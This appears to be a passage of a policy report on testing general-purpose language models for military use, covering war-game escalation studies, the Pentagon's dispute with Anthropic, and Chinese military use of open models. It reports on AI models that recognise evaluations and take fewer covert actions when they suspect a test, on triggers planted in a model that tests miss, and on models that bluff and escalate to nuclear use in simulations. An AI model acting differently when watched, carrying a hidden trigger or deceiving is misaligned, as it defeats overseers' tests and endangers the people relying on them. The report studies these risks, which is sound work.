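This comes to 20,640 trials per version, or about 83,000 for four versions, roughly a sixth of the original figure. The reduction depends on sorting the uses correctly, which isn't easy because some work, such as summarising, looks clerical but isn't.

Testers can also save work by giving every version the same reports, because they then write the correct answers only once and people need to read only the summaries that changed. They might also run the full set once a year and a tenth of it on each of the other three versions, which brings the total down to about 27,000. But on their own, 300 clean trials of a new version show only that it fails less than 1 time in 100. The stronger claim depends on the new version resembling the old one, and only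 the developer really knows whether it does. Reused tests may also end up in training data if they pass through the developer's servers, and a good score could then mean that the model has memorised the answers.

Random sampling cannot rule out a planted trigger, however large the sample. The rule of three gives an upper bound on a tool's failure rate only for inputs like those in the test, and an enemy who knows the trigger can choose an input that contains it.

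### Language models in simulated crises

A model's summary can be checked against the reports it summarizes, but when a military staff asks a model what to do in a crisis, there may be no correct answer to compare its advice with. Researchers have therefore run models through war games and observed what they chose.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera et al., 2024), a language model played eight imaginary countries at once. Each simulation lasted 14 turns and began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no crisis. On every turn, each country picked from 27 kinds of action, ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences. The researchers ran each starting point ten times with each of five models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, a version of GPT-4 without the usual safety training, Claude 2 and Llama 2. All five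 escalated in ways that were hard to predict and tended to build up arms even when there was no crisis at the start. In rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The GPT-4 version without the usual safety training was the most erratic, which suggests that a developer's choices late in training can affect how a model behaves in a war game.

That experiment included no people, so it could not show whether officers would have done better. For *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) put 214 national security experts into 48 teams, gave them a fictional crisis between the United States and China, and had OpenAI's models simulate the same teams. There was considerable agreement between people and models on broad strategy, but they differed on particular actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Instructing a model to treat the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did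 not significantly change its choices. The simulated discussions were also oddly harmonious, which is a defect if staff discussions are meant to find flaws in a plan.

In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024) compared answers that five models gave in their own words. All five gave materially different advice when the researchers repeated a question or slightly changed its wording. The Pentagon's guidebook describes this sensitivity, which matters for the arithmetic because testing one phrasing doesn't show how a model will respond to others.

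The models in these experiments are now outdated, and a later study gives a better idea of what has changed. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen et al., 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2 72B and a small Llama model recommended escalation more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o did, so an army that switched suppliers could change how escalatory its advice was without noticing. The models also tended to recommend milder actions for China and Russia than for the United States and Britain.

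Kenneth Payne of King's College London used newer models in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each model played each of the others six times and a copy of itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match. The models bluffed, and they reasoned at length about whether their opponents were bluffing.

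At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. Full strategic attacks were rare, but no model surrendered or gave in to its opponent's demands, and threats led to escalation more often than compliance. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost in the open-ended games, but it became far more aggressive and won most of the games with a deadline.

That last result is the most useful one for testers. Anyone who had tried GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have called it cautious and been wrong about how it behaved under a deadline. Even if the games had been independent, the headline figure of 20 games out of 21 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76 to nearly 100 per cent, and they were not independent, because three models played one another repeatedly. The rate is also specific to this game, in which Payne gave the models a ladder of options that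 included nuclear weapons and asked them to win. The models answered to nobody, and no real people could die.

None of these studies tested a fielded military system. In a headquarters, the model would have different instructions and real reports, and a commander would be free to ignore its advice. The studies can't be used to estimate how often a staff would follow escalatory advice, and the most important thing to measure is probably whether tired officers take the first option on the screen. The results do show that the choice of model, its final training and small features of the situation can change the recommendations. This is a good reason to test the finished product in the crisis conditions where people would use it, and again after every update.

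### When a model recognises the test

Every calculation above assumes that a model behaves in trials as it will in use, but there is growing evidence against this. Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1.

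A model's recognising a test is a problem because it can affect the model's behaviour. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) found that models took fewer covert actions when their reasoning mentioned that they might be in a test, and that changing this awareness changed their behaviour.

Military testers should worry more than most that a model will recognize a test, because invented reports are easy to spot. Reports from a patrol that always writes in complete sentences, near a village that does not exist, look like an exercise. Testers could use real reports, or run the model silently beside the human staff for a few weeks and then compare its output with theirs. The second method is slow, but it is as close to real conditions as peacetime allows. It would not reproduce a nuclear crisis, and a model that assumes any such crisis is a game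 may be right in every test but wrong if a real one occurs.

### The case against commercial models

Some critics think that better tests would not address the main problem. *Mind the Gap*, a 2024 paper by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, argues that governments have worried too much about whether a public model could help someone build a biological or nuclear weapon. Meanwhile, armed forces were already using AI for surveillance and targeting, where a failure can kill civilians now. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker add that a commercial model may contain personal information and planted text, and that no known method reliably removes either. They conclude that it may be necessary to keep military systems, and personal data, separate from commercial foundation models altogether.

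Engineers who build nuclear plants or military aircraft work to thresholds of acceptable risk that society settled over decades. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) argue that AI firms have replaced this approach with vaguer evaluations of their own, and that a supposed arms race has made the lower standard look acceptable. In their view, a foundation model that cannot meet the standard for a safety-critical system should not be used in one.

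The American government has chosen the opposite default. The White House memorandum of June 2026 directs agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, and to customise or build their own only where security or the mission makes a commercial product unsuitable. It also calls for agencies to have the most advanced models without delay, and Pentagon deadlines add to the pressure to adopt them quickly. One argument for this default is that a model an army trained for itself would probably be less capable, and far fewer people would have used it and found its faults. It would not necessarily be cleaner either, because training a model to write fluently takes a vast amount of text, and an army would have to get much of it from the same public websites that commercial developers use.

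Another reply is that the tool should be compared with human analysts, who also drop the word "may", particularly when they are tired. The army can find out which does worse by giving the same old reports to the tool and to a shift of tired analysts. The British aviation authority suggests that good system design can also contain some failures. Even with the same model, a tool that shows the original sentence beside each line of its summary is much safer than one that does not.

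These replies work quite well for a tool whose output somebody can check. They are weaker for targeting, where time is short and the person checking may have less information than the software appears to have. They also don't address the point about planted text, which differs from a tired analyst's mistakes because an adversary can make the model fail on command. Khlaaf, West and Whittaker seem to be right about systems whose failure would kill people before anyone could intervene, but too sweeping about other systems.

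### Testing private models before release

Civilian institutes have done much of the government testing of private models so far. In a national security memorandum of October 2024, President Joe Biden made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the main point of contact for developers. He told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their public release. The test subjects included cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and a model's ability to act on its own. The National Security Agency and the Department of Energy would run classified tests in cybersecurity and nuclear matters. No firm had to take part, so AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* classes the document as applying mainly to government.

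By the end of 2024 the American institute and its British counterpart had jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, and published their findings. In 2025 the British institute was renamed the AI Security Institute, and the American one was renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The institutes' tests, like other tests before public release, covered dangers to the public rather than military tasks. But the institutes have resources that a defence ministry often lacks, including staff who test frontier models all year and, in some cases, access to models before the public has it. A ministry could start from the institutes' results and reserve its own trials for uses specific to the military.

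Donald Trump replaced the October 2024 memorandum on 5 June 2026, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called the old text outdated and blamed it for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. The new memorandum still provides for testing, and gave defence and intelligence officials 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for national security AI. It also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. Its definition of robustness covers performance "outside intended operating conditions", which is more demanding than testing within a well-defined use and suits a general-purpose model better.

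Testing before release now has a different basis, an executive order of 2 June described in Klare (2026), *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. The order lets the NSA decide when a system counts as a "covered frontier model". Companies can voluntarily submit such models for government review before public release, so that the developers can repair any flaws. Cyberattacks seem to be the main concern, since the order followed the discovery that Claude Mythos was very good at finding flaws in existing software.

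The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so its findings may reach military users more easily than a civilian institute's did. But the NSA is secretive, and if it takes over work that the institutes used to publish, the American armed forces could know more about the models they buy while everyone else knows less. The review also remains voluntary, so a developer that is in a hurry or in a dispute with the government could decline it.

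### Tests that a rival never sees

When the British Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, it wrote in the cover note that its leadership, its staff, Parliament and the public needed assurance that it was adopting AI safely. It did not list foreign governments among them. This is normal for test rules, because officials write them so that their own side can trust its equipment, and any effect on a rival is incidental.

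A rival can still learn something from the published rules, and it may also notice when officials skip a step. Directive 3000.09 lets the deputy secretary waive the senior reviews of an autonomous weapon in cases of urgent military need, but the waiver clause does not cover the section on testing. A provision in the U.S. Congress, *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, would require the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about a waiver within 30 days and give its reasons. A foreign government would learn of the notice only if someone made it public.

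Outsiders can more easily see that a military is neglecting testing than that it is testing well. Hegseth's halving of the test office was public, but outsiders cannot see whether the remaining staff are testing a planning model properly. The test results would be the most informative evidence, but they are also the evidence an army has most reason to hide.

Under Directive 3000.09, a good weapon works despite enemy countermeasures, and minimising failure, according to its glossary, does not mean "never engaging targets". A rival facing such a weapon would take little comfort from learning that it had passed its tests. The rival would be more interested in whether a planning model recommends escalation when it has a deadline, as GPT-5.2 did in Payne's games, but the directive does not require testing for this.

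Governments could release more about their methods without revealing a weakness, as Horowitz and Scharre proposed in 2021. They might publish how many trials a high-risk use requires and what counts as a failure. Two governments could also agree on a set of crisis scenarios, run them on their own planning tools and exchange only the totals. Either could cheat, or show the other a less aggressive model than the one it uses. If a rival's army has built on a model with published weights, a government can itself run the scenarios on that model, though it won't have the integrator's instructions or the later training.

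A promise to test currently gives a rival very little reassurance, because in a crisis the rival would have to decide how to react without knowing whether the tool it faced had been honestly tested. Testing still makes everyone somewhat safer, since a tool that has been through 3,000 honestly conducted trials is less likely to cause an accident than one that has not.

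## US military contracts and the dispute with Anthropic

The best public record of an armed force buying general-purpose models comes from the United States, mostly because one of the purchases led to a lawsuit. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed agreements with four developers in 2025. Early in 2026, it began to insist on contracts that allow any lawful use of the models. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon then tried to exclude it.

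### Four developers and a platform

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since November 2024. They first accessed it through Palantir as the integrator, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*. From March 2025 they could also use Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers that has different safeguards from the civilian version.

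The larger agreements came that July, when the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each was worth up to $200 million, though the firms may have received much less. The money was for "agentic AI workflows", in which a model carries out a chain of tasks instead of answering one question. CDAO called its approach "commercial-first". Staff at the major commands already had access to commercial models through an Army system, and others could use them inside larger platforms such as the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and sensor data for commanders.

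In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models to its three million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*. They will find far more uses for a general-purpose model than any tester could list. The Political Declaration's phrase "well-defined uses" was already hard to apply to a single headquarters where staff could type any request into a model, and it is harder to apply across the whole department.

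### Thirty days and any lawful use

In the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told CDAO to agree a schedule with suppliers that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". As worded, this requires the ability to deploy a model within 30 days but lets officials wait longer. Hegseth also made this ability "a primary procurement criterion", so a developer that can't meet the schedule may lose the next contract.

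Hegseth also gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until early July, to put standard "any lawful use" language "into any DoW contract through which AI services are procured". The Pentagon was to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Defense One (2026) took this to mean that a use of AI need only meet the Pentagon's ordinary legal standard for force, not a higher one for machines. The clause does not strictly contradict the Political Declaration, because a contract can permit every lawful use while each headquarters still specifies in writing a narrower use for its own tool. The developer, however, loses any say in that narrower use.

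Thirty days is not long for testing. By the earlier calculation, a headquarters with 40 approved uses would need almost 4,000 hours to test one new version in full, or a month's work for about 24 people. Sorting the uses by risk reduces this to about four people, which seems feasible if somebody has prepared the test reports in advance.

The strategy prioritizes speed. Hegseth listed "test and evaluation" among the areas where the Pentagon must remove obstacles, and created a monthly board that can waive any requirement Congress has not written into law. Directive 3000.09 and the test office's manual are both Pentagon policy, so the board could presumably waive parts of them. Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means how far a model does what its makers and users intend. This is a clear statement of priorities,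 and foreign governments can read it too.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

The dispute with Anthropic began before the memorandum. In the autumn of 2025, the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon told the company to remove all its usage restrictions, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military customers were already looser than its civilian ones, allowing analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The company agreed to drop most of the remaining limits but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

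Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft clauses from 4 December 2025 to 4 March 2026. Amodei objected to autonomous warfare mainly because he did not think Claude could do it reliably, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

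The two limits were only contract terms, and Anthropic had no technical means to enforce them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or switch off a model once it was on military systems. One safeguard in Claude Gov gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the safeguard could not block anything. If a military unit had broken the terms, Anthropic might have learned of it from the press or not at all.

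A refusal that a developer trains into a model takes effect even if the user has never read the contract. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A developer that wanted to restrict an army would do better to rely on training than on a contract, and the Pentagon came to fear that Anthropic would train in such restrictions without telling anyone.

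### From an ultimatum to a ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. Anthropic's head of policy attended, and the government has not disputed her account. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the firm's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The two threats seem inconsistent, since one treats the firm as a danger and the other treats it as indispensable.

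On 26 February, Anthropic publicly refused to give the Pentagon the access it wanted. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon, not private companies, but wrote that the firm could not "in good conscience" agree.

The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and other agencies that were using it six months to phase it out. On Truth Social he accused the firm of trying to "STRONG-ARM" the military. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade every military contractor to do any business with Anthropic, including business unrelated to defence. He made the formal determination on 3 March. Days later, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

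Michael set out the Pentagon's reasons in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, after both announcements. He argued that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". He objected to the firm's terms, its statements in the press, and what he described as a demand for a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic's leaders had said at a meeting on 4 December that the Pentagon would have to call the firm in real time for an exception to one of its limits.

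During the lawsuit, Anthropic submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it had no access to Claude once the Pentagon installed it. The government then changed its sabotage argument, saying that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version. Michael's emails also made it harder to explain why the government had designated Anthropic a national security risk. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, Michael wrote to Amodei about a draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

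### The case for each side

The Pentagon's best argument, which has little to do with sabotage, is that an elected government, not its supplier, answers for how its forces fight. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, stressed the "operational uncertainty" that arises when a mission depends on a firm that reserves control over lawful uses. A phrase such as "mass surveillance" needs interpreting, and a commander can't wait for a company's lawyers during an operation. The problem would also grow with the number of suppliers, since a system that switched between four models could be subject to four sets of limits, each worded differently.

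The worry about poisoned updates also has some basis, because a buyer's tests could easily miss a planted trigger like those in the *Sleeper Agents* experiments. But any developer could plant one, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case against Anthropic in particular depended on its distrust of the company.

Anthropic's best argument is that a manufacturer knows where its product fails and may decline to sell it for a job it cannot do safely. Both limits had been in the firm's military terms from the start, and the Pentagon gave it a top-secret facility clearance, after an 18-month review, while those terms were in place. The Pentagon has also said that it does not intend to use Claude for the two disputed purposes, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, accepting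 the limits would have changed little for the Pentagon in practice, though it would still have conceded the principle.

The reliability argument will probably weaken as models improve. The surveillance argument is partly a view about what the law should forbid, and opponents can fairly reply that this is a matter for Congress. Still, the Pentagon could have acted on its own best argument by buying from another supplier, and Anthropic had offered to make that switch easy. The dispute became a constitutional case more because of the ban's severity than because of the Pentagon's choice of supplier.

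### Two courts

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws that have to be challenged in different courts. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled on the merits on 27 August. Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, had given the firm no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused a law about adversaries who sabotage or subvert military systems. Lin rejected the claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. The court noted that the Pentagon remains free to choose its own AI supplier. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal.

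In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial management of how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. On 25 September, the court ruled two to one for the Pentagon. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in its information systems posed a risk covered by the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority also found no breach of the Constitution. That finding is hard to reconcile with Lin's ruling, although Lin considered a much wider set of measures.

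Critics of the appeals ruling think it stretches the law. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling even though Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body that had backed Anthropic in court, warned in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that contractors now face more uncertainty about what counts as a supply chain risk.

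On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The case was still open in November, when Morse (2026) judged from three earlier cases that the full court would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*).

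As of December 2026, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems, and contractors may not use Anthropic's models on defence contracts. MeriTalk described this in April as the practical effect of the designation. Lin's ruling went against both the order to other federal agencies and the boycott of Anthropic's unrelated business. The break was never complete. According to news reports that Lin cited, the Pentagon's National Security Agency began deploying Anthropic's new Mythos model in April.

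### The other suppliers

Hegseth told Amodei in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors and none of them had raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon as the break with Anthropic became public. In an internal message that later leaked to the press, Amodei dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater". Amodei was not a neutral judge of a competitor, and Lin described the layer only as something OpenAI and the Pentagon had "allegedly agreed to", so the court papers show very little about what it does.

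The Pentagon had options besides Anthropic. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) noted in January that the Pentagon planned to put xAI's model, Grok, on both classified and unclassified networks. Some OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity, but their employers kept selling to the Pentagon.

The January strategy also makes suppliers easier to replace. Hegseth told programme managers to build systems from interchangeable parts, documented well enough for another firm to connect a new one without the main contractor's help. This protects the Pentagon if a developer goes bankrupt or raises its prices. It also means that a developer's refusal restricts only the use of its own model. A military staff that may not use Claude for a task can give the task to another model, perhaps on the same screen.

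### Commercial models in operations

Official statements are the strongest evidence that American forces have used commercial models in actual operations. The appeals court wrote in April that the Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 "in connection with various military operations", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Michael went a little further in his memorandum, complaining that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of their technology "in our warfighting systems" during active operations.

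Michael later traced that complaint to a remark made to a software vendor by an Anthropic executive he did not name. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the firm did not object to that use. Lin does not name the operation or explain whether the executive had doubted Claude's ability, the legality of the task, or something else.

The US military has also confirmed that it used "advanced AI tools" in the conflict with Iran and said that humans make the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. "Advanced AI tools" could mean anything from a language model to software that sorts drone footage. The claim that an algorithm picked out a school in Iran from old data is still unproven, and any such algorithm may not have been a commercial model. Hegseth's strategy includes a project to build AI agents for battle management,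 "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but this was a plan in January and is not evidence that the military has used such agents.

A general-purpose model, Claude, is therefore confirmed to have supported American military operations. The official statements don't say whether it summarised reports or proposed targets, a difference that would matter a great deal to a rival state.

### What a foreign government could learn

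Anthropic's terms limited the American military, at least on paper, for as long as the Pentagon accepted them. No other government could inspect those terms. A foreign analyst who relied on the firm's civilian policy would have drawn the wrong conclusions, because the military version permitted offensive cyber operations. Even a stolen copy of the contract would not have shown whether the Pentagon was complying, since Anthropic itself could not see how the Pentagon used its model.

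Anthropic's limits offered foreigners little. The one on mass surveillance protected only Americans. The one on lethal autonomous warfare would have interested a rival state, but the Pentagon had no duty to tell other states when it rejected the term or changed supplier. The Stockholm measures require notice of a large exercise, but an army can drop a developer's restriction on autonomous weapons overnight without notifying anyone. In this case the world found out because the president announced the break on social media.

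The lawsuit revealed more about one military's use of a general-purpose model than any summit or declaration has. Foreign governments can learn from the court papers when the Pentagon started using Claude, through which firm, and what kinds of work its terms allowed. They can also learn that cloud providers and the Pentagon evaluate each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and that the installed model does not change by itself. Two cautious governments might agree to exchange such facts. But these became public because a supplier sued its customer, which rivals cannot count on happening again, and they are already going out of date.

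The public dispute may also have made a rival government less confident about US intentions. The Pentagon said it does not intend to use Claude for autonomous warfare, which is mildly reassuring. But it refused to put this in a contract and then tried to drive Anthropic out of the defence market, which weakens that reassurance. A suspicious government will probably give more weight to the refusal, even if the Pentagon was defending its authority and had no such weapon in mind.

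### What a contract could require

Supporters of state-to-state measures can reasonably reply that the measures bind armed forces, which buy their models. A government that has promised to test and document its military AI can require the developer to help by writing the promise into the contract. An army has no other direct way to compel a developer, because it cannot pass laws and the industry decides whether to follow voluntary standards.

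Such a contract could include several useful terms, and the Pentagon already has something close to a few of them.

| Contract term | What the army would gain | Nearest American practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Records of training data, tests and known faults for its auditors | Hegseth's strategy asks for documents on how parts connect, but not on training |
| Notice of updates | Time to retest, and a description of what changed | A White House memorandum of June requires the government's knowledge and approval of material changes |
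| Access for testers | Trials before fielding, ideally with the model's weights | The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new Claude model, without Anthropic's supervision |
| Fault reports | A warning when a civilian customer finds a serious failure | Hegseth's strategy has no such requirement |

Documentation would support measure F of the Political Declaration, on auditable development, more than any other contract term, but it would also be the hardest to obtain. Notice of updates would be easier to obtain, because a developer knows when it has trained a new version and could add a page on what it altered and which refusals it changed.

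The dispute offers some support for the procurement argument. Anthropic made special models for national security customers and gave up most of its restrictions on military use, so a large buyer can get a developer to change both its product and its terms. Contract terms can also apply further down a supply chain. The Pentagon ordered officials to put the ban on Anthropic's products into all current and future agreements with defence contractors. It could add a documentation requirement in the same way, which would reach a developer that sells only to an integrator.

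Repeat business might even help when a contract comes too late to affect training. A firm that hopes to sell its next model can keep better records while training it, if it knows that the customer will ask for them.

However, a contract's terms depend on what the buyer wants, and in 2026 the Pentagon mainly wanted speed and freedom of use. The 30-day criterion discourages long trials and thorough documentation. The "any lawful use" clause does not prevent an official from asking for training records, but a developer that supplies them slowly could lose the contract to one that delivers its model quickly without them.

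A defence ministry also has less leverage as an ordinary customer than the dispute suggests. Anthropic feared losing multiple billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, far more than its contract's $200 million ceiling. That estimate reflected all the measures against the company, including Hegseth's order to contractors, which Lin found he had no authority to give. A ministry that threatens only to take its own business elsewhere has much less to bargain with, and a small country's ministry has less still. A ministry that uses a model with public weights may have no contract with the developer.

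The treatment of Anthropic may also discourage developers from reporting faults candidly. Michael held it against the firm that its leaders had questioned a use of Claude during operations. An engineer at another developer who suspects that a model is failing in a military system now has a reason to keep quiet, or at least to consult a lawyer before speaking up. Trade associations and a group of AI employees told Lin's court that they feared similar effects. A contract could protect suppliers that report technical concerns in good faith, with very little burden on the Pentagon.

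Governments can extend a promise about their armed forces to developers mainly through procurement, but they have to choose to use it that way. Another state would benefit only if it knew the terms. Contracts are usually confidential, but their standard clauses need not be, and Hegseth's strategy shows that the Pentagon can be blunt in public about what it expects from suppliers. If the Pentagon published clauses on testing and updates in the same way, a rival would know what an American supplier had to do before a headquarters could use its model, though it would still have to trust that the supplier had done it.

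## The Chinese military's use of commercial and open models

The Pentagon had to negotiate with Anthropic because only Anthropic could supply Claude. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), often don't need to negotiate with a developer, because anyone can download many of the models they want. Outsiders know about the PLA's use of these models mainly from academic papers, patents and procurement notices, which are good evidence of what the PLA wants but much weaker evidence of what its units use.

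### A tool built on Llama

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and advising on operational decisions. Two of the three institutions behind it belonged to the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reported that the team fine-tuned an early 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, whose weights Meta had published, to answer questions on military subjects.

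The researchers wrote that ChatBIT outperformed some models that were about 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4. They did not explain how they had measured this or say whether the tool was in use. They had added only 100,000 records of military dialogue to Llama's training, which Joelle Pineau, then a Meta vice-president, called "a drop in the ocean" beside the trillions of text fragments used to train most models. The comparison is a little unfair, because ChatBIT kept most of what Llama had learned from Meta's own training. Still, ChatBIT may have been only a prototype, and Reuters could not confirm what it could do. In a second paper, two researchers at AVIC, a state-owned aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train jamming strategies for aircraft.

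Chinese researchers used Llama without Meta's permission, although its terms of use prohibited military applications. Meta's director of public policy called any use by the PLA "unauthorized", but the company had few ways to enforce its terms on people who already had the weights. A few days later, Meta allowed American military contractors to use Llama (Fortune, 2024).

### DeepSeek in the tenders

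By 2025 the PLA could choose among strong Chinese models, notably DeepSeek's models and Alibaba's Qwen family. That June, the security firm Recorded Future (2025) judged it "very likely" that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had adapted foreign and domestic models for intelligence work, but only "likely" that the PLA had bought such tools.

Two studies that October relied on procurement records. Reuters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and notices, and found a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen (Taipei Times, 2025). It could not verify all of them. In *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, Cheung and Lau (2025) counted dozens of notices over six months for tools based on DeepSeek. Even the higher count is a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement platform, which carries around 25,000 a day, and Cheung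 and Lau call adoption "nascent".

The most striking claims come from organizations with something to promote. Norinco, a state-owned arms maker, unveiled a DeepSeek-powered support vehicle that drives itself at 50 kilometres an hour. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, and that human planners would need 48 hours. Reuters could not verify the researchers' claim, and the match between 48 seconds and 48 hours is a reason to doubt it.

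The complaints are easier to believe, because people who report specific faults have probably run the models, at least in a laboratory. Cheung and Lau cite Chinese military experts who found DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous craft, and reports that its V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively. Defence institutes also objected that some trials were too small to support firm conclusions, a problem any army faces with a purchased model. The clearest statement of everyday use comes from a senior designer of the J-15 and J-35 fighters, who said his team was using DeepSeek, though this is aeronautical research rather than use in a fielded weapon.

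### What researchers found in 2026

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to find and translate the documents, then read a large subset themselves. Most of the requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting. Many were for tools to support commanders' decisions, which the PLA hopes will make up for perceived weaknesses among its officers.

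In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reported on a longer run of procurement notices, including requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek system to translate, extract key information, answer questions and draft documents. This resembles the tool for summarising intelligence described earlier, except that users can still type into a text box. Other buyers wanted DeepSeek to help control groups of unmanned vehicles, or to support propaganda and "psychological attack". McFaul and Bresnick had a reason to stress military uses because they were arguing for tighter limits on chip exports, but they acknowledge that public documents cannot support comprehensive claims about what the PLA has adopted.

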